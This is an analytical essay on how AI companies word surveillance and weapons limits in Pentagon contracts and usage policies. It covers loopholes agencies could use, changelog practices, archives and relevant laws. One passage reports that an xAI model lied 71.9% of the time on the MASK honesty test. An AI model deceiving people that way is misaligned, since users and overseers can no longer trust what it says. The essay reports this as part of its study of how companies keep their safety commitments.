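In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concluded, in a passage quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Bix (1991) traces the idea partly to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that no definition can provide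 for every possible case.

"Surveillance" also has unclear borderline cases. An agent who follows one woman's phone from hour to hour is clearly conducting surveillance. It is much less clear whether the agent is doing so by asking a model to summarise last year's visitor logs from an army base. A company gets too many requests to judge each one separately, so it has to write its rules in general terms.

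Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, answered Hart with an example in which residents want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the rule against vehicles was hardly meant to keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the example to insist that a rule's language can never settle a case by itself. Even if that claim goes too far, it is a good reason to write down a rule's purpose, because otherwise the customer and the company can each supply a convenient one later.

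### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to decide in advance what to forbid. Standards take more work to follow and apply, because drivers and courts have to decide later what they forbid. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

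A precise limit is easier to check but also easier to get around. Suppose a contract forbids an agency from using a model to search the records of more than 1,000 Americans a day. An auditor can check this by counting log entries, but the agency can search 999 people's records every day, or have two offices search 1,000 each. A ban on "excessive" searches could cover both workarounds, but the auditor and the agency might argue for years about whether 999 is excessive.

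In ordinary law, a court eventually decides what a standard means. A dispute over a Pentagon contract may never reach a court, so a standard is less useful there than in a traffic code.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when somebody decides what it requires, so a long text can still be a standard. OpenAI's July 2026 principles run to five pages, but the company expects later decisions to settle much of their meaning.

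### Four wordings and five situations

Google's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance range from fairly precise to very general. Google's April 2026 contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance", according to eWeek, which quotes The Information. The sentence ends with a phrase about appropriate human oversight. OpenAI's February contract extract bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and the March addition bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In July, OpenAI rejected domestic "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring".

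Five situations show where these wordings differ:

- **Bulk purchase:** the Pentagon buys a year of location records for every phone in Denver and has the model work out where each owner lives, works and worships.
- **Records already held:** the Pentagon has the model profile two million people from its old visitor logs, most of them Americans.
- **Foreign residents:** the Pentagon has the model read what every foreign student in the United States posts online and keep a file on each.
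- **Incidental collection:** a military unit intercepts a foreign shipping company's messages and has the model summarise who wrote to it and why. The results include details about 4,000 American customers.
- **Local police:** a city police department uses its own access to the model to log everyone who visits a housing estate.

In the table, "forbidden" means the text clearly rules out the use, and "unclear" means someone could reasonably argue either way. "Allowed" means only that this text does not forbid the use, though a law or another company policy might.

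| Situation | Google, April | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk purchase | Unclear: "should not" may create no duty, and suitable oversight may be enough | Unclear: purchased data may not be "private", and any rule may count as a constraint | Forbidden: the text names the "procurement or use" of commercial data | Unclear: an official could authorise it and set some limits |
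| Records already held | Unclear: for the same reasons, and a search may not be "surveillance" | Unclear: a search may not be "monitoring" | Unclear: a search may not be "surveillance", and the logs are not commercial data | Unclear: the text covers "analysis", but an official could authorise it |
| Foreign residents | Unclear: "domestic" seems to include them, but "should not" is still weak | Allowed: the ban protects only "U.S. persons" | Allowed: the ban protects only "U.S. persons and nationals" | Unclear: the text protects them, but not from authorised monitoring with limits |
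| Incidental collection | Unclear: an operation aimed abroad may not be "domestic" | Allowed: an order that the contract cites permits it | Allowed: the unit did not intend to monitor Americans | Unclear: this may not be a "domestic use" |
| Local police | Allowed: the contract binds only the Pentagon | Allowed: the contract binds only the Pentagon | Allowed: the contract binds only the Pentagon | Unclear: the text covers police partners, but a police chief could authorise the log |

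Only one of the twenty verdicts is "forbidden", while seven are "allowed" and twelve are "unclear". These situations are deliberately hard, and the texts would more often forbid cruder abuses, such as secretly reading every American's email with no legal authority or limit.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. Google's four "unclear" verdicts become "allowed" if "should not" creates no duty, and OpenAI's one "forbidden" verdict becomes "unclear" if "consistent with applicable laws" limits the March ban. The February verdict on incidental collection rests on Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad even when they also pick up Americans' data. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, made this point in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

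The March text is the closest to a rule. It produces the only firm ban, but anyone who wants to watch foreign students can see that the text does not protect them. The July text is a standard that arguably applies to all five situations but does not clearly decide any of them.

### Drafting practices and what they cost

Many of the "unclear" verdicts come from words the documents do not define. If the February contract had defined "monitoring" to include searches of stored records, the Pentagon could not argue that profiling people from old visitor logs falls outside it. But a definition takes time to negotiate and may become outdated as technology changes. It also shows the customer exactly which activities the limit does not cover.

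Examples of what a limit does and does not cover help people who have to apply it quickly. Google could have settled the main doubt about its 2018 weapons clause by saying whether analysing drone footage broke it. But readers tend to assume that anything missing from a list of forbidden uses is allowed, so the company should state that the list is not exhaustive. Customers will also try to describe new projects so that they match the permitted examples.

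Drafters should describe what the model may not produce and avoid words about intent, because an auditor can inspect outputs but not motives. A rule that ignores intent also makes an honest mistake a breach, so the contract can give the customer a few days to delete and report an accidental result.

A limit in a contract that refers to a law or government policy should give the date of the version that applies, so that later changes cannot loosen the limit. A fixed date also stops the limit from tightening if the law becomes stricter, so the contract can require whichever version protects people more. Staff then have to follow two sets of rules, and somebody has to decide which is stricter.

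The contract should also specify who decides unclear cases, which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about. An independent auditor would favour neither side, but would need a security clearance, would cost money and might be too slow in an emergency.

Stating a clause's purpose helps with cases that nobody foresaw, but it also lets either side appeal to that purpose when the wording is against them. If a clause aims to protect "ordinary people", for example, an agency might claim that nobody who attends a violent protest is ordinary.

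Finally, a company should have to give its reasons and wait before it loosens a limit. The wait gives staff, customers and the public time to object, if they hear of the change. It also delays the repair of a bad rule, such as one that stops the police from searching for a missing child. An exception for emergencies would help, but a company might claim that an urgent contract is an emergency. The waiting period should apply to any change that permits something previously forbidden, because companies often loosen and tighten a text in the same revision.

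### Turner's proposal to Google

Alex Turner combined most of these practices in the 25-page proposal that Google did not adopt. Turner wrote it for Google's negotiations with the Pentagon and later published a version for any company that supplies AI to governments (Turner, 2026, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*). It proposes two limits, which Turner calls Standards, and a group of employees to review contracts against them.

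Standard 1 requires "appropriate human control" over each attack. Turner keeps the Pentagon's word "appropriate" but specifies what it requires. An identifiable person must form an independent judgment about the target, the risk to civilians and the law. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them does not meet the standard, even if somebody nominally approves each one. A drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model would therefore violate Standard 1, although OpenAI's July principles might permit it.

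Turner exempts defensive systems and defines them, which OpenAI's executives did not do in 2024. The exempt systems may engage only weapons, munitions or unmanned vehicles "actively in flight toward" the people or property they protect. A strike on the launch site does not qualify, even if the military calls it defensive.

Standard 2 forbids using the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless facts about each person already justify an investigation. Turner wrote it to close several of the gaps in the table:

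- Bulk data includes purchased records, and the agency's own definition of "collection" makes no difference.
- Everyone on American soil has the same protection as a citizen, and analysing records about any of them requires an individual legal order from a federal judge.
- Americans keep that protection when an agency picks up their data by accident.
- The limit covers state and local police as well as the military.

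Standard 2 would forbid the Denver purchase, the files on foreign students and the profiling of the shipping company's American customers. It might not forbid the other two situations, because Turner exempts "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes". The Pentagon could try to claim this exemption by announcing that it screens its visitor logs to keep buildings safe, and a police department could do the same by putting up a sign about its log at the housing estate.

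Turner's text is also inconsistent. One passage requires an order from a federal judge, but another exempts the analysis of named people under any "individualized legal authorization" that the relevant jurisdiction recognises. In some places that might include a records demand that no judge has seen. Even a careful 25-page document leaves some cases unclear, though Turner limits this in Standard 1 by resolving ambiguous cases "in favor of coverage".

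To enforce the Standards, the company would supply models for targeting or surveillance only where it could monitor their use and suspend them within 72 hours. On networks with no outside connection, it would supply only models built for narrow tasks such as translation, under licences that expire after a year. If a customer demanded "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses.

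A seven-member Review Body would check contracts that might involve either Standard, normally within ten business days. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with governments, and one from outside AI research and engineering. They could not block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule them but would have to explain why in writing, and a yearly report to the company's AI employees would state how often this had happened. The reviewers could veto only the removal of the monitoring and suspension tools.

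Turner took care to stop executives from weakening the Review Body unnoticed. Any change to its powers would require 30 days' notice to AI employees, with reasons and a list of unresolved findings. Cutting its budget or leaving seats empty would count as a change. The Standards have less protection against unnoticed changes. Turner writes that they remain in force until Congress passes an adequate law and the reviewers agree to retire them, but employees would be told of a change only after it was made, within two business days.

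The public would learn very little from this arrangement and would have to rely on employees to object or leak information. The yearly report is internal, and Turner has a company lawyer attend the reviewers' meetings so that the company can keep their records out of court. This was partly a concession to executives, who might accept reviewers more readily if the records could help the company in a lawsuit without helping its opponents.

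According to Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Demis Hassabis passed Turner's proposal to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues gave it a first review, but the senior staff did not respond before Google signed the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the proposed terms, but argues that Google could then have declined the deal.

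### A model clause and some ways round it

A shorter clause for a contract with a government agency could use the same practices:

1. The agency will not use the model to profile any person in the United States, or any American abroad, from bulk data, unless a court has issued an order that names the person and rests on facts specific to that person.
2. A "profile" is any output that links an identifiable person to their movements, contacts, beliefs, health or finances. "Bulk data" is any set of records about more than 100 people, however the agency obtained it.
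3. This clause covers, for example, using phone records to find out who attended a protest. It does not cover counting the phones at a protest, or running the payroll of the agency's own staff. The examples do not limit paragraph 1.
4. The purpose is to stop the government from building files on people whom it has no individual reason to suspect.
5. An independent auditor, chosen by both parties, may read all usage logs and decides unclear cases. Until the auditor decides, the ban applies.
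6. If the model produces a forbidden profile by accident, the agency breaks this clause only if it uses the profile or fails to delete and report it within three days.
7. "Court order" means an order that meets the law of December 1, 2026, and any stricter law passed later.
8. A change that permits anything this clause forbids takes effect 60 days after the parties publish the new text and their reasons.

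This clause would forbid the first four situations, and the fifth if the police department had signed it. But suppose an agency that has signed it wants to identify everyone who attended a march in Atlanta.

The agency could ask the model to write a program that matches phone records to names, then run the program without the model. It could argue that paragraph 1 doesn't apply because the model produced software and not a profile, though paragraph 4 counts against this. Adding "or to build or improve a tool that does so" to paragraph 1 would close this gap. Anthropic made a similar change in its November 2026 policy.

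The agency could also divide the phone records into files of 100 people each. The parties could count all the records the agency is able to combine, but the auditor would then have to judge which records those are instead of just counting names.

The agency could take a more respectable route and ask a judge for one court order naming 40,000 people, citing the same fact about each, that their phone was near the march. The auditor might object that this fact is not "specific to that person", but each phone was there. A longer definition of "specific" would help, but a sympathetic judge could still interpret it to allow the order.

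Better wording in the contract cannot fully prevent the two parties from avoiding paragraph 8. They can let the contract expire and sign a new one without the clause, or agree to delete the waiting period before making other changes. To address this, the company would need to promise publicly to announce any weaker terms at least 60 days before signing a contract that contains them. It could withdraw that promise too, but people would be more likely to notice.

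An agency could get around the clause most simply by keeping the auditor from seeing the logs, for example by classifying the project and delaying the auditor's security clearance for a year. In *AI in defence*, the law firm Hogan Lovells doubts that contract wording alone can protect a supplier in this kind of dispute, and recommends technical controls such as permissions, audit logs and approval routes. A company could set the model to stop working whenever the auditor loses access, but the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires military and intelligence agencies to prevent companies from doing so.

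## Version histories, notice and outside records

A 60-day wait before weaker terms take effect would be about twice as long as the notice OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their November 2026 usage policies. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI gave no notice before it deleted its ban on military use in January 2024.

| Revision | Notice before it took effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 10, 2024 | None on the public record |
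| Google's AI principles, February 4, 2025 | None; Google announced the update the same day |
| Anthropic's usage policy, September 15, 2025 | Some weeks; Anthropic announced it in August |
| OpenAI's usage policy, October 29, 2025 | Unclear; the changelog entry has the same date, but part of the text was online by October 3 |
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 12, 2026 | 35 days |
| OpenAI's usage policy, November 20, 2026 | 30 days |

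### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's usage policy now has its effective date and a link to the previous version at the top, and a changelog of 14 entries going back to February 2021 at the bottom. Readers can fill in a form to hear about updates. The link to the previous version seems fairly new, because a cached copy of the October 2025 edition in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Usage Policies* shows the date but no link. Anyone looking for the January 2024 text may therefore still need an outside archive.

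OpenAI also summarised the latest changes in a help article, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026). During the notice period, OpenAI used the article to tell customers that the old version applied until November 20. It has since rewritten the article in the past tense and added a link to the old text.

Anthropic keeps replaced editions of its usage policy online, with a notice that they are archival. The June 2024 edition links to the one before it. Anthropic also offers to email people when the policy changes. But the policy has no changelog, so to see what changed, readers must trust the company's blog posts or compare the editions themselves.

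Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a changelog that lists nine numbered and dated versions, five of them since February 2026. The numbers are useful when revisions come that quickly, because a critic can cite version 3.3 and readers will know which text that is.

Notice helps only if people can find the change. OpenAI's summaries left out its new power to exempt partners. Critics had 30 days to object, but they could discover that power only by comparing the texts. The help article didn't invite comments on the policy, and its only question to readers was whether the article was helpful.

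A version history also covers only its own document. Meta never wrote its permission for the US military into the Llama licence, so even a complete history of the licence would not show it.

### A better changelog entry

A good changelog entry gives the dates when the company posted the new text and when it takes effect. It quotes the important words the company removed or added, and shows whether customers may now do something the old text forbade. It also gives the reason for the change, links to both texts, and lists any existing contracts that stay under the old rules.

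Even one line can name the use concerned. OpenAI's entry for February 26, 2021 reads, "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators." By contrast, its January 2024 entry mentioned only a "clearer" policy and "more service-specific guidance". From what the company said at the time, it could have written something like this:

> Effective January 10, 2024, we no longer list "military and warfare" among our prohibited uses. Armed forces may now use our services for work such as planning fuel deliveries, unless another rule forbids it. Developing weapons is still prohibited, and we now also prohibit using them. We have replaced our ban on "activity that has high risk of physical harm" with a rule against using our services to harm yourself or others. The new rule covers harm that is not physical, but may not cover work that contributes to harm indirectly. We made these changes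 so that we can discuss national security projects, including cybersecurity work with DARPA. The previous text and a full comparison are available.

An entry like this takes more work. OpenAI rewrote most of its policy that day, and few people would read an explanation of every changed sentence. But OpenAI could have explained only the changes that allowed something previously forbidden, and left readers to find the rest in the comparison.

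OpenAI's lawyers might also have worried that a customer would treat the line about fuel deliveries as a promise. But to write that line, the company would have had to decide whether its rule on harm allowed such work, and its spokesperson would not fully answer that question.

A specific entry can still be wrong, as Anthropic's 2025 claim about its police rules seems to have been. But readers could test that claim by comparing the two texts, while "clearer" is too vague to test.

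### Archives and watchdogs

Outsiders need their own copies because a company can edit or remove its archive. The best-known source is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages. Journalists used it to report Google's deletions in 2025. However, it saves pages at irregular intervals and does not alert anyone when a rule changes.

Open Terms Archive is a project that automatically tracks changes to companies' terms. Contributors give it a document's web address and specify which part of the page contains the text. Its software checks the page several times a day, records new versions and shows the differences line by line.

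Outside records of companies' terms can stop being updated. A law clinic at the French university Sciences Po started Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection in September 2023, and it covered 141 documents from 48 AI services. Volunteers took it over when the research project ended, and tracking stopped on December 1, 2025. A smaller Open Terms Archive collection, *GenAI EU*, had begun three weeks earlier. It is hosted in Bremen and checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. It tracks the terms that apply in the European Union, so it may miss wording that a company shows only to Americans.

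Business customers sometimes keep copies too. The software company Databricks hosts a printout of OpenAI's policy dated November 7, 2025.

None of these archives can show when a company keeps a rule but interprets it differently. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tries to detect this by comparing AI companies' safety policies with their conduct. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the project's Watchtower site. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

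These findings depend partly on how the watchdog reads the rules. When OpenAI released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

Researchers can also monitor the models themselves. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues, tracked what they refused, and found that this method can detect unannounced changes in company policy. The method works for models the public can use, but not for a version on a classified military network.

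### What a commercial tracker can get wrong

ConductAtlas, which sells alerts and analysis, follows 59 AI platforms, according to its *AI governance observatory*. It stores a copy of each version of a document with a digital fingerprint, a string of 64 characters that a standard formula calculates from the text. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, so anyone who later receives a copy can repeat the calculation to check that nobody has altered it.

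A fingerprint shows that two texts differ, but not whether the difference matters. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) lists five changes to OpenAI's policy between May 23 and July 29, none of which altered a rule. The site had begun monitoring the policy on May 11, 2026. On June 25, it recorded that a list of languages had disappeared from the top of the page, and four days later that a language menu had appeared there. For July 26, ConductAtlas counted two modified sentences, although it found identical text before and after.

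The site rated all five changes as low in severity and explained that the policy itself was the same, but someone who only counted entries would think OpenAI had revised its rules five times in ten weeks. Open Terms Archive should avoid most of these false alarms because its contributors can leave menus out of the text it checks.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) makes a more serious error about February 27, 2026, when Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. It lists this government decision as a change to Anthropic's policy, under the category "Modified", although Anthropic had not modified the policy.

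The entry discloses that it is an editorial record, not the result of an automated comparison. But its "verified" fingerprint comes from a copy of the policy taken on March 6, a week after the supposed change, and the entry includes no earlier copy to compare it with. The site still describes the entry's reference number as "suitable for legal filings".

A tracker like this helps readers find out when a page changed and get the old text. Anyone who wants to show that a company changed a rule still has to read both versions.

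### Legal duties in December 2026

The main laws and codes on AI transparency do not require companies to announce usage policy changes in advance or to publish military contracts.

| Law or guidance | Status | Duty when a text changes | Does it reach usage policies? | Does it reach military contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a materially changed safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Partly: developers must list general restrictions when they release a model | No, and it gives way to conflicting federal contracts |
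| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Partly, as in California | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Keep a changelog of the safety framework with reasons, and give the text to regulators | Partly: companies keep old documentation for regulators | No |
| FTC warning of 2024 | Guidance | Do not quietly loosen data practices after the fact | Only where terms deal with consumers' data | No |

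The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the most detailed of the American laws, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

That deadline can fall after the change has had its effect. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It published the change promptly, but if SB 53 had applied then, the company could have waited until about three weeks after the release to explain it.

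The law does not require companies to keep old versions online, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer might therefore break the law by publishing a misleading summary of a weaker safety framework, but probably not by doing the same for a weaker surveillance rule, because the law defines catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt or the value of property lost in certain kinds of incident.

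SB 53 applies to usage policies only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must then publish a report that includes any "generally applicable" restrictions on the model's use. If the developer deleted its ban on weapons the next day, it would not have to publish its restrictions again until its next such release. Readers could compare the two reports, unless the developer had only linked to its current policy. Private exceptions are not generally applicable, so the reports can leave them out.

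The law is even weaker for military work. It does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract.

Companies may also be able to keep some promises outside the law by publishing two documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's compliance document is much thinner than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. On that view, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the law did not require it to justify the change, although it did so publicly. California's attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy also fits the law's broad definition of a framework.

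New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version uses California's size thresholds and also excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk. Developers must publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

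A new state office will be able to add publication requirements, so New York could later require advance notice or public archives. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Both state laws could face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

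The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code requires companies that sign up to attach a changelog to every update of their safety framework, with a version number, a date and an explanation of "how and why" the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. The measure does not require them to publish the changelog.

The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties that the code covers.

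The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the code, has companies keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. That documentation includes acceptable use policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. European regulators may therefore be able to obtain, on request, old wording that a company has removed from its website, but the public has no such right. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

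On February 13, 2024, five weeks after OpenAI deleted its military ban, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, published *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), whose full title warns against "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service". The warning concerns companies that adopt "more permissive data practices" and tell consumers only through a retroactive change to their terms, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024) explains. It is not about bans on military use, though its title might seem to describe what OpenAI had done.

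The FTC had a precedent from two decades earlier, when it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading course Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy without notice so that it could share customers' data, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). A company that starts training its models on old private chats could face a similar charge, but letting an army use those models does not change what the company does with anyone's data. A subscriber might argue that the military ban was part of the reason they paid for ChatGPT, but the FTC's warning does not cover that claim.

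### Ways to see a contract

Since these laws do not open military contracts to the public, outsiders depend mainly on information requests, staff and independent reviewers.

Freedom-of-information requests can produce the actual wording, which is better evidence than a company's summary. But they apply to government agencies, not companies, and agencies can withhold classified passages and trade secrets. The contract papers released in September 2026 came out only after a lawsuit, with many passages blacked out. Requests in California will not produce developers' incident reports or their assessments of risk from internal use, because SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law.

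Employees may know about a contract much earlier. SB 53 protects only those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The act does not mention journalists.

Suppose an engineer learns that a new contract lets the Pentagon profile Americans from purchased data. Such profiling is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the act would not protect the engineer even if incident response was part of the job. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, but it might not apply either, because "all lawful uses" permits only what the government considers legal. If the terms are classified, the engineer could also face prosecution for disclosing them.

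An outside reviewer with a security clearance would avoid that problem. The reviewer could compare the signed contract with the company's public description and publish only whether the two match, which would reveal little about military operations. For OpenAI's red lines, this would answer the main question critics have raised. But the company and the Pentagon would both have to agree, and they would probably choose the reviewer. Gallagher also warns that a company can easily pass an audit if the standard is weak. A reviewer might truthfully confirm that a contract bans "unconstrained monitoring" without asking what the ban leaves out.

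### Does publicity reverse a change?

Publicity has occasionally reversed a change. Open Terms Archive's *Impact Statistics* describes a case in which the French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir used the archive to discover that a large online service had removed a clause from its terms. The group contacted the company 48 hours after the change, and the company restored the clause in under five days. But the clause was legally required, so the group did not have to rely on the threat of bad press alone. The archive also chose this example to show its own usefulness.

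In the archive's other, less encouraging example, it detected in January 2025 that Meta had weakened its hate speech rules, within hours of a public statement by the company's chief executive. Several French outlets reported the change, but the archive does not claim that Meta restored the old rules.

The AI companies' record looks more like Meta's. The comparison of revisions found fourteen limits that had been narrowed, and none appears to have been restored to its old form, although the press reported most of the changes. OpenAI added a requirement for national security approval in October 2025, 21 months after the deletion, but nothing shows that the criticism caused it.

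The clearest success is the March 2026 amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which came within days of a public backlash. Critics could object to specific wording, the Pentagon was willing to renegotiate, and customers could easily leave. Anthropic's Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store on February 28, according to ConductAtlas. Publicity can also change what a company does without changing its rules, as when Microsoft disabled services for the Israeli military after The Guardian's report.

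There is little sign so far that advance notice makes objections more effective, though it should, since a company can amend a draft more easily than a policy already in force. OpenAI's help article listed the same four changes before and after the 30-day notice period.
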